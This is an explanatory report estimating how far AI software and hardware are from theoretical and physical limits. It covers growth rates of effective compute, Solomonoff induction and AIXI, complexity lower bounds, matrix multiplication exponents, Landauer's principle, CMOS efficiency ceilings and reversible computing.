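# How much time and compute AI would need to approach the theoretical limits of intelligence

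## What is being estimated, and in what units

Modern AI systems learn by doing very large amounts of arithmetic on data. A system's capability depends on how much arithmetic its developers can pay for and on its design, which includes the learning algorithm, the selection of data and how people use the finished model. Designs have improved quickly for more than a decade, so a fixed amount of arithmetic now produces a far more capable system than it did in 2012. This improvement must eventually end because mathematics and physics limit what any learning system can do with a given supply of data, energy and time. Forecasters want to know how far away those limits are and how soon AI might come near them, because the answers would help predict how much, and how abruptly, AI could improve after it matches people. Their estimates differ by many factors of ten.

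Part of the disagreement comes from conflating three quantities. The first is the distance to the ceiling, the level beyond which further improvement on given hardware is impossible in practice. This distance is a ratio of how efficient the best achievable designs are to how efficient today's are. The second is the computation needed to search for those designs by proposing candidates, training them and discarding the failures. This is an amount, and it costs money. The third is calendar time.

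The ratio does not determine how much compute is needed. Researchers could cross a wide gap with little compute if small experiments reliably picked out good designs, while a narrow gap would take a lot if they had to train every candidate at full size. The time needed depends on the amount of compute, but also on how many experiments can run at once and how long each one takes. Calendar time is what matters for takeoff speed, the usual name for how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

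### FLOP, orders of magnitude, training and inference

The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure comes up in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Forecasters express ratios between such numbers in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so 12 OOMs is a factor of a trillion.

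AI models require computation at two stages. Training happens once and sets the model's internal parameters, while inference happens every time someone uses the model afterwards. More computation at one stage can partly substitute for computation at the other. For example, "reasoning" models get better results by using more computation at inference to generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A figure for falling training costs therefore can't by itself establish the cost of using a model, or vice versa.

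### Effective compute

Researchers use effective compute to measure better designs and bigger computers on one scale. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains it with a graph of capability against training computation. A better algorithm or better data shifts the whole curve to the left, so developers reach each level of capability with less computation. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and effective compute is that gain multiplied by the physical computation. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation of the old one, a developer who uses it with 10²⁵ FLOP has 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, relative to the old method.

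In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind about what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends. The computation that a dollar of hardware buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result about 3-fold a year. Together these multiply to 11.25-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10-fold, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Hardware and spending alone multiply to 3.75-fold, close to the roughly 4-fold yearly growth they report for the largest training runs.

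Spending growth is the least durable of the three, since spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. If it stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed workload by at least a factor of 4 a year, on the same report's figures. More recent growth figures for physical computing capacity depend on what is counted. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, and growth in its capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold. The second measure includes memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic.

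The algorithmic factor is much harder to estimate. Early work at OpenAI tracked the computation needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. The usual figure for language models, also about 3× a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. As MIRI points out, their data cover 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They exclude the post-training that turns such a model into an assistant or a reasoner. A 2025 paper, also led by Ho, estimated about 6× a year using a capability scale that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). With 6 instead of 3 in the DeepMind calculation, effective compute grows more than 22-fold a year.

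All of these figures are rough. The Epoch essay lists a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× for the older estimate and 2× to 50× for the newer one. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Some of the statistical models also assume that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false. One critic argued that, because of this assumption alone, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than a published estimate. The essay gives its author's best guess as 10× a year for software alone, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This 10× is easy to confuse with the DeepMind figure, which also includes chips and spending.

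### What falling prices measure

The trend in prices looks faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and report that it falls about 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do so for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a score is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive.

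This is the price of using a model, so we can infer little about training efficiency from it directly. Cheaper chips, better algorithms, more efficient ways of serving many customers, and thinner profit margins all lower the price. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind, reports prices falling 5- to 10-fold a year from all causes together. Genewein and colleagues attribute about 3-fold a year of that to algorithms, which would put the algorithmic part much closer to the ordinary estimates for training.

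Even as a measure of price, 13× describes only the cheapest model that passes a threshold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses posted prices, adjusted for capability, to build an index for the whole market in text and code models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the adjusted price per token (a fragment of a word, the unit in which model use is sold) fell only about 40% a year. Zhu's data do not establish that the price per completed task fell at all, although they cover too few of the cheapest models to test the Epoch result. A buyer would have to keep switching to the cheapest adequate model to get something like the 13-fold decline. The cheapest-model figure is more relevant to a question about technical ceilings than the market-wide one, but it still reflects profit margins and chip prices.

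### Downward and upward gains

An efficiency gain can mean the same capability for less computation (a downward gain) or more capability for the same computation (an upward gain). The Epoch essay gives an example of each. For the downward gain, it uses DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT and kept 97% of BERT's capability for 3% of the training computation. For the upward gain, it uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This upward gain works out at 2× to 5× a year.

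The distinction matters because better designs do not shift the curve to the left by the same factor everywhere. The factor varies for at least two reasons.

DistilBERT illustrates one of them. This kind of imitation, known as distillation, requires a stronger model that already exists. It reduces the computation needed for an old capability without making any new one reachable, which may be why downward gains look so fast. MIRI's post measured these gains directly by finding the model with the least training computation at each level of capability and tracking that minimum through 2023–2025. The computation needed fell by a median of 16× a year across capability levels, and by about 60× a year on a weighted average. Its author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, and called this "catch-up" progress, distinct from progress at the frontier. Catch-up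 progress affects how quickly an existing capability spreads to developers with smaller budgets. Estimating how far AI could go beyond its present best requires looking at upward gains.

The other reason is that some improvements help large models more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it displaced. By the Epoch essay's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the combined gain from the transformer and later improvements is over 20,000-fold. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP. But if it is even roughly right, a single number for "algorithmic progress" is meaningful only for a stated scale, and developers have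 obtained much of the gain simply by building larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes close to 90% of the gains it can account for, measured in orders of magnitude, to scale-dependent innovations.

Upward gains are also harder to measure, because they require a comparison with something nobody has done. If a new method is worth a factor of 1,000 at the frontier, the old method would have needed 1,000 times the computation to match it, and usually no one has run it at that scale. The difficulty becomes extreme with a gap of 12 OOMs. For the DeepSeek model, a downward gain of 12 OOMs would mean training an equally capable model with about 4 × 10¹² FLOP, less than the smallest of the transformer experiments used. An upward gain of the same size would mean achieving with today's computation what would take present methods about 4 × 10³⁶ FLOP, if they could do it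 at all. It is quite possible that only one of these can be done.

### From orders of magnitude to years

If efficiency multiplies by a constant factor g each year, closing a gap of G orders of magnitude (OOMs) takes G ÷ log₁₀(g) years. Twelve OOMs is a natural test case because Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, gives about that figure for how much software can still improve.

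| Trend extended | Growth per year | Years to cover 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency, older estimate | 3× | 25 |
| Hardware and algorithms, with flat spending | 4× | 20 |
| Training efficiency, newer estimate | 6× | 15 |
| Effective compute (Genewein and colleagues) | 10× | 12 |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13× | 11 |
| Catch-up efficiency, MIRI's upper figure | 60× | 7 |

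The gap is the same in every row, but the time needed to close it ranges from 7 to 25 years. The Epoch essay's interval for software, 2× to 50× a year, gives a wider range of 7 to 40 years. Any predicted date therefore depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, even if the ceiling is held fixed.

Some of the rows also divide the software gap by the wrong rate. The gap of 12 OOMs should be divided by the rate of software progress, but the 10× a year for effective compute also includes better chips and more of them. Forethought counts the room for those separately, at about 6 OOMs for chip technology and 5 for chip production using energy captured on Earth. At the combined rate, the combined gap of 23 OOMs would take 23 years to close. For software alone, the 3× and 6× rows are the better match, or 12 years if the Epoch author's guess of 10× a year is right.

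A constant rate is a strong assumption over a gap of 12 OOMs. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which is a little over 4 OOMs, or just over a third of that gap. Progress could speed up if AI takes over the research, or slow down as the easier improvements run out.

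## What the theoretical limits of intelligence are

Dividing the gap between today's AI and the limits of intelligence by a growth rate would give a date for reaching them, but measuring that gap requires knowing where the limits are. Theorists have tried to set upper limits by describing a perfect learner with unlimited computation, looking for the best program that fits on a particular machine, and proving that a problem needs at least a certain number of operations. All of these limits are real, but none of them gives the distance from today's systems in orders of magnitude.

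### Prediction with unlimited computation

Ray Solomonoff worked out an ideal form of learning from data in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit in a sequence of zeros and ones. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from, and it gives shorter programs more weight. Before any data arrive, the probability of a sequence x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

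where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and the length is in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight. As data come in, programs whose output disagrees with them drop out, and the weights of the remaining ones determine the next prediction.

Solomonoff also proved how accurate these predictions are. Suppose that the data come from a source μ with computable probabilities, and that the shortest program for computing them is K bits long. This length is the source's Kolmogorov complexity. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 1, and square it. As Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, states the theorem, the expected sum of these squares is at most −½ ln P(μ), where P(μ) is the weight that the true source had at the start. That weight is at least 2^(−K),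 so

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K ≈ 0.35 K.

If K is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, the expected total squared error is at most about 347,000, however long the sequence is. Over a trillion bits, the average squared error is below 3.5 × 10⁻⁷, or a typical error of 0.0006 in the predicted probability. On average, the learner's predictions are off by 0.1 or more on at most 35 million of those bits, or 0.0035%.

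Solomonoff's bound is weak when there is little data. Predicting 50% for every bit gives a squared error of at most 0.25 per bit, and the bound guarantees a lower total error only after about 1.4 × K bits. Nobody knows K for human language or the physical world, so nobody can use the bound to calculate how much less data a perfect learner would need than today's models.

The bound also covers only data, not computation, and no finite amount of computation is enough to calculate P(x) exactly. That would require knowing which programs eventually output x. Some do so only after running for a very long time, others run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program will ever finish. We can approximate P(x) from below by running more programs for longer and adding each one's weight when it outputs x, but we can never tell how much weight is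 still missing.

### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extends this method from prediction to action. His starting point is that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but would not solve the problem of driving a car, because nobody has stated precisely what that problem is. His agent, AIXI, comes with a general statement. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. The environment can be any computable process. AIXI rates every possible plan by

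value of a plan = Σ 2^(−length of q) × (total future reward if q is the true environment),

where the sum runs over all programs q that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far. It then takes the first action of the best plan. Exploration needs no separate rule, since an action that reveals something useful raises the reward the agent can expect later.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is the sum of its expected rewards in all computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's complexity. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Like Solomonoff induction, both AIXI and the score are incomputable. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is therefore not one of the computable processes it considers, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. Recent work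 has extended the theory to deal with this.

The agent with the highest average performance over all computable worlds may not perform best in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody would want to ride in a car controlled by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, whereas Google's driving system has a great deal built in. Google's system would do worse than AIXI in worlds that have nothing to do with driving. Genewein and colleagues reply that the fair comparison is with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. They accept that a specialised algorithm may still beat that AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set of tasks becomes very broad.

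The score's weights make this problem worse. A single environment of 1,000 bits contributes at most 2^(−1000) of the maximum reward, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the world that AI systems work in is at least that complex, their performance there hardly affects their score.

The weights depend on the programming language. The universal computer that runs the programs is called the reference machine, and the choice of machine hardly matters for prediction in the long run. Any universal computer can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the machine adds at most that length to K. An interpreter of 10,000 bits adds at most about 3,500 to the bound on total squared error, and this amount doesn't grow with more data.

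A predictor sees the same data whatever it predicts, so the data eventually correct a bad starting point. AIXI lacks this protection because its actions affect what it sees, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. Suppose the reference machine has a very short program for a world in which any action except sitting still ends all reward forever. AIXI would sit still and never collect the evidence that it lives in a different world. Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that unlucky or adversarial choices of reference machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is entirely subjective.

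Leike and Hutter also weakened an older argument for AIXI. Hutter had shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He and Leike later showed that when the class of environments includes all computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that never does anything.

One possible fix is to allow only reference machines that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, but someone then has to choose the standard machine. Özkural proposes basing it on the laws of physics, which would tie the score to the world AI systems work in. But this would require a complete description of physics in the form of a computer, which nobody has. Until someone settles the choice, the score has no natural scale, and a claim that today's systems are some fraction of the way to AIXI has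 no fixed meaning.

### What a computable version costs

Hutter also constructed a computable version, AIXI-tl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle. AIXI-tl first searches through formal proofs to find the programs that provably never overstate the reward they will get. In every cycle it runs all of these programs and takes the action of the one with the highest reward estimate. There are about 2^l programs of the permitted length, so each cycle takes around t × 2^l steps.

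This much computation is infeasible for any program of interesting size. Özkural cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations so far, which is about 2³⁹⁹. With l = 400, which is enough bits for 50 characters of plain text, AIXI-tl could exceed that in a single cycle, even if every program ran for only one step. Universal search, a general method of finding programs by running all of them, needs a similarly exponential amount of computation.

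Hutter proved that AIXI-tl is at least as intelligent, by his own definition, as any agent restricted to l bits and t steps, but AIXI-tl itself uses 2^l times as many steps. It would be more useful to have an agent that stays within t steps and matches every other agent with the same limit. According to *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early account of the same work, such an agent may not exist.

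Some ways of approximating the ideal take less compute. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large network to predict internet-scale data is one of them, because better prediction amounts to better compression and the approximation improves with scale. They see this as some reason to think that present methods could go far beyond human level without hitting a fundamental barrier, though they call the argument incomplete and inconclusive. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that present methods lead towards the ideal, not how much more efficient they could become.

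### The best program for a finite machine

A more relevant limit is what the best possible software could do on a given computer. A machine with one gigabyte for its program can hold any one of about 2^(8 × 10⁹) different programs, a number with 2.4 billion digits. Each program has a definite score on a fixed measure, such as the expected share of tasks from some collection that it completes within an hour. Because the number of programs is finite, at least one has the highest score. Hutter uses the same reasoning for an agent with a limited lifetime and finitely many possible inputs and outputs. Such an agent has finitely many possible behaviours, so a designer who knows the environment can find the best one by going through them all.

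This argument requires no theory of how intelligence works to show that every machine has an upper limit. It doesn't show how high that limit is, because it holds whether the best possible program is twice or a trillion times as efficient as today's.

It also doesn't guarantee that anyone would recognise the best program. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* raises Rice's theorem as an obstacle: no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has some non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. But the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory and time. On a finite machine with a time limit, a tester can run the program and see what it does, though this may take a lot of compute.

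Comparing even two candidate programs can take a lot of testing. Suppose one completes 90.0% of tasks and the other 90.1%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, a tester would have to give each program about 720,000 randomly chosen tasks. Halving the difference quadruples the number of tasks needed, so small improvements near the limit would be hard to tell from luck.

The tester also has to be able to judge the answers, and Yampolskiy points out that nobody has solved the problem of testing intelligence above one's own level. This problem would matter little for factoring a large number or writing a formal proof, where checking a solution is far easier than finding it. It matters more for tasks like long-term strategy, where results may take years to appear and have many causes.

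There is also no single obvious score for intelligence. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. Different weightings of the two games can have different best programs, so the ceiling is defined only once someone has chosen the weights. Programs can already reach the ceiling on some narrow tasks. Researchers have solved checkers, for example, so a program can play it perfectly.

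A ceiling on training efficiency is also hard to define, because a program can contain knowledge before any training. A program that already contained the trained parameters of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would match that model without training, so, taken literally, the minimum training compute for that capability is zero. Estimating the ceiling requires deciding how much knowledge designers may write in beforehand, and allowing more raises the ceiling.

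### Lower bounds on particular problems

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The limits it sets don't depend on a definition of intelligence. Yampolskiy argues that some classes of problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that those solutions will improve through more hardware, not higher intelligence. This argument assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast general method of solution. Genewein and colleagues observe that such limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods often need far less computation in practice. A proof that the hardest instances are intractable therefore does little to limit how well a system can do on ordinary ones.

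Many lower bounds also rest on unproved assumptions, and one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of them. Trying all assignments takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds relied on the hypothesis. They propose replacing it with a weaker assumption that rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every constant ε > 0.

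The refutation overturned a limit that theorists had relied on for decades, but the new algorithms are useless in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older ones. The original version needed an estimated 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, and Majdoddin's improvements reduced this to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹), a number with 2.6 billion digits. In a much easier case, counting the solutions when there are only as many conditions as variables, the crossover is at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, still more than Lloyd's figure for all the operations in the history of the universe. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever its constants.

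Matrix multiplication is a case where the limit is now exact. It combines two n × n tables of numbers into a third, and neural networks spend most of their computation on it. The schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the result, for a total of n³. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks, and to blocks within blocks, reduces the total to about n^2.81. Later methods lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It cannot be less than 2, because there are n² entries to produce, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021).

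The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that algorithms exist with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, but did not construct one. On 24 November it released a proof that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. An algorithm with a lower exponent would make it possible to compress a certain kind of computational network repeatedly, until it required less computation than a minimum that OpenAI had proved separately.

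For n = 10,000, the exponents give the following counts if every method has the same constant factor:

| Exponent | Multiplications | Saving over schoolbook |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (schoolbook) | 10¹² | 1× |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 6× |
| 2.371 (best before September 2026) | 3 × 10⁹ | 330× |
| 9/4 (proved optimal) | 10⁹ | 1,000× |
| 2 (what many expected) | 10⁸ | 10,000× |

By this estimate, lowering the exponent from 3 to 9/4 saves a factor of 1,000, which is ten times less than the savings would have been if the exponent had turned out to be 2.

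The two methods have different constants, however. A method with exponent 9/4 takes roughly C × n^(9/4) operations for some constant C, so it needs fewer operations than the schoolbook method only when n is larger than C^(4/3). If C is 1,000, the two methods break even at n = 10,000, and the thousandfold saving disappears. If C is 10¹², they break even at n = 10¹⁶, where each matrix has 10³² entries.

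*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that shows why the constants get so large. Its basic step recovers c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications by fitting an extra input into positions that would otherwise stay empty. The encoded inputs are slightly longer than the originals, which cancels part of the saving. A larger c gives a lower exponent, with a limit of about 2.367 for c = 10, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000. To get close to these limits, the algorithm has to repeat the step across many variables and many rounds, so it saves multiplications only on extremely large blocks. Pass describes the algorithm as "galactic", the usual term for one that is faster only at sizes nobody will ever encounter. Earlier record-holders had the same problem, and Quanta Magazine (2022) described them as purely of theoretical interest.

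The lower bound does hold at ordinary sizes. Maier reports that for every n of at least 2, an arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. For n = 10,000 this is 5 × 10⁸, so the schoolbook method uses at most 2,000 times the minimum. Strassen's method closes only a small part of that gap, and it is unknown how much of the remaining several-hundredfold gap can be closed at this size. Mathematicians can therefore know a limit exactly without knowing, to within a factor of 100, how much computation is needed in practice. The uncertainty is greater for AI because neural networks can often work with approximate products, and a better design might need fewer multiplications in the first place.

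## How far hardware is from physical limits

Physics limits how many FLOP a computer can perform per joule of energy, and engineers measure chips in the same unit. Energy is a sensible basis for comparison because a data centre can draw only so much power and get rid of only so much heat. Forethought estimates that today's chips are about 6.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the limit for conventional computing.

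### Landauer's principle

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information releases heat. A memory cell that may hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. Total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered by at least the same amount, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum for one bit is

E = k_B T ln 2,

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought rounds this down to 3 × 10²⁰.

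The next step is to convert erasures into FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it loses about 8 bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and assumes 10:

- 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule
- 3 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹³ FLOP per joule today = 3 × 10⁶, or 6.5 OOMs

NVIDIA's specifications support the figure for today's hardware. They list a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its new Rubin chips at 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives the power of one chip as 1.8 kilowatts, so the chip alone does 9.7 × 10¹² operations per joule. These are peak rates, and real workloads run below them.

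### Bits, errors, speed and wires

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic for an ordinary circuit. A multiplier consists of many logic gates, and Landauer's limit applies to each irreversible gate separately. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) lists five common designs for multiplying 8-bit integers, which use between 33 and 384 gates. At one erasure per gate, the gap shrinks to between 5 and 6 OOMs.

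In principle, the number could be far below ten. The minimum heat from a whole computation depends on how much more information its inputs hold than its outputs. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) applies this to a trained model with a single parameter, which multiplies each input by a known constant. The minimum is close to zero, because anyone who has the output can work out the input. For matrix multiplication, two n × n matrices of 8-bit numbers hold 16n² bits, and their product, at the same precision, holds 8n². The lost 8n² bits, spread over about 2n³ operations, come to 4/n bits per operation, or 0.0004 when n is 10,000. But a machine can approach this minimum only if it never erases intermediate results, and conventional chips erase them constantly.

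Landauer's minimum is also too little energy to hold a bit reliably. In a simple model, heat flips a bit with probability e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. If E is only k_BT ln 2, that probability is one half. NVIDIA's older H100 chip has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, there would be about 60 errors a second with a barrier of 40 k_BT, and about one every three months with a barrier of 60 k_BT. The higher barrier is 87 times Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) likewise allows one to two OOMs for reliability. With this allowance and realistic gate counts, the gap is between 3 and 5 OOMs for a chip that discards the energy at every switch.

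Landauer's minimum applies to erasure with no time limit, and faster erasure releases more heat.

Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic in present chips. Ho and colleagues collected these typical figures, where a femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules:

| Operation | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's minimum for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit FLOP | 150 fJ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 fJ | 2 × 10⁸ |
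| Reading a bit from main memory | 5,000 fJ | 2 × 10⁹ |

Reading a single 8-bit number from main memory uses as much energy as about 270 16-bit operations. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving it doesn't have to erase anything. In practice, a chip has to charge a wire to send a signal and then loses that energy as heat. The charge needed per centimetre of wire at a given voltage stayed about the same from 2007 to 2022.

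Cooling the chip doesn't reduce the minimum total energy. Landauer's minimum is a hundred times lower at 3 K than at 300 K, but a refrigerator that moves heat from 3 K to 300 K releases at least a hundred joules at the warm end for every joule it removes. With a perfect refrigerator this exactly cancels the saving, and a real one uses more energy than a perfect one.

### The ceiling for present chip technology

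Nearly all chips use CMOS, a technology in which transistors store bits as electric charge and throw the charge away when they switch. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient CMOS could become by adding up its two main costs:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + energy to charge the wires.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" assumes 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch and 30 to 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation, with similarly wide ranges for the length, voltage and capacitance of the wires. Random sampling from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule. The size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so the 16-bit estimate is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. This is 207 times the H100's efficiency, or 2.3 orders of magnitude higher. The range within one standard deviation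 is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

The newer Rubin chip's peak rate is still about 130 times below the ceiling for 16-bit numbers and about 240 times below it for 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the chip is only 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. Much of the recent improvement in advertised efficiency therefore comes from using shorter numbers, and 4-bit numbers can't be shortened much further.

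The CMOS ceiling is over 4 OOMs below Forethought's Landauer-based one. At the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, each switch takes about 60 times Landauer's minimum energy, and an 8-bit operation takes about 1,200 switches instead of 10 erasures. Together these account for a factor of 7,200, and wires account for most of the rest. Going beyond the CMOS ceiling would require a different kind of switch, far simpler circuits, or both.

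Some engineers think that CMOS is closer to its limit. Slides from Sandia (2023), a US national laboratory, estimate that only about a 10-fold improvement remains. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, report that the industry's own roadmaps project only about a twofold improvement in the efficiency of logic gates over the next dozen years. They attribute this to the minimum energy difference that a transistor needs to work reliably, which making transistors smaller does not avoid. Both work at Vaire Computing, a company developing an alternative to conventional CMOS. Their figures cover individual gates, while the 200-fold estimate includes savings from better circuits and shorter wires, so the estimates conflict less than they seem.

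Efficiency per joule differs from efficiency per dollar. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If the chips became free, the cost of computation would fall only 11-fold. Any further drop would require cheaper electricity or more FLOP per joule.

### The brain

Human brains are somewhat more energy-efficient than current chips, if the usual estimates are right. Forethought assumes that a person's learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it gets about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The Rubin chip gets about a fifth of that at its peak 8-bit rate. The comparison is rough because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, and any error in the 10²⁴ figure changes the result by the same factor.

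The brain also uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. According to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), one nerve impulse uses about 23 × 10⁻¹² joules, enough to erase 7.8 billion bits at the limit at body temperature. An impulse typically reaches several thousand other cells, so the energy used per connection is still around a million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Beating the brain's efficiency could still be hard, because chips, like neurons, have to send reliable signals over long distances.

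### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but computing doesn't strictly require erasure. An adder that returns 4 has lost whether its inputs were 2 and 2 or 1 and 3. A machine that kept its inputs could use less than this minimum, but it would soon run out of memory. Storing ten bits per operation, a Rubin chip would fill its 288 gigabytes in 13 microseconds. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) points out that adding blank memory doesn't solve the problem, because preparing it also takes energy.

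In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed how a reversible computer could calculate without erasing anything. It runs the calculation forward, copies the result, and then runs the calculation backward to return its working memory to a blank state. This takes twice as long and needs enough memory to store every intermediate state.

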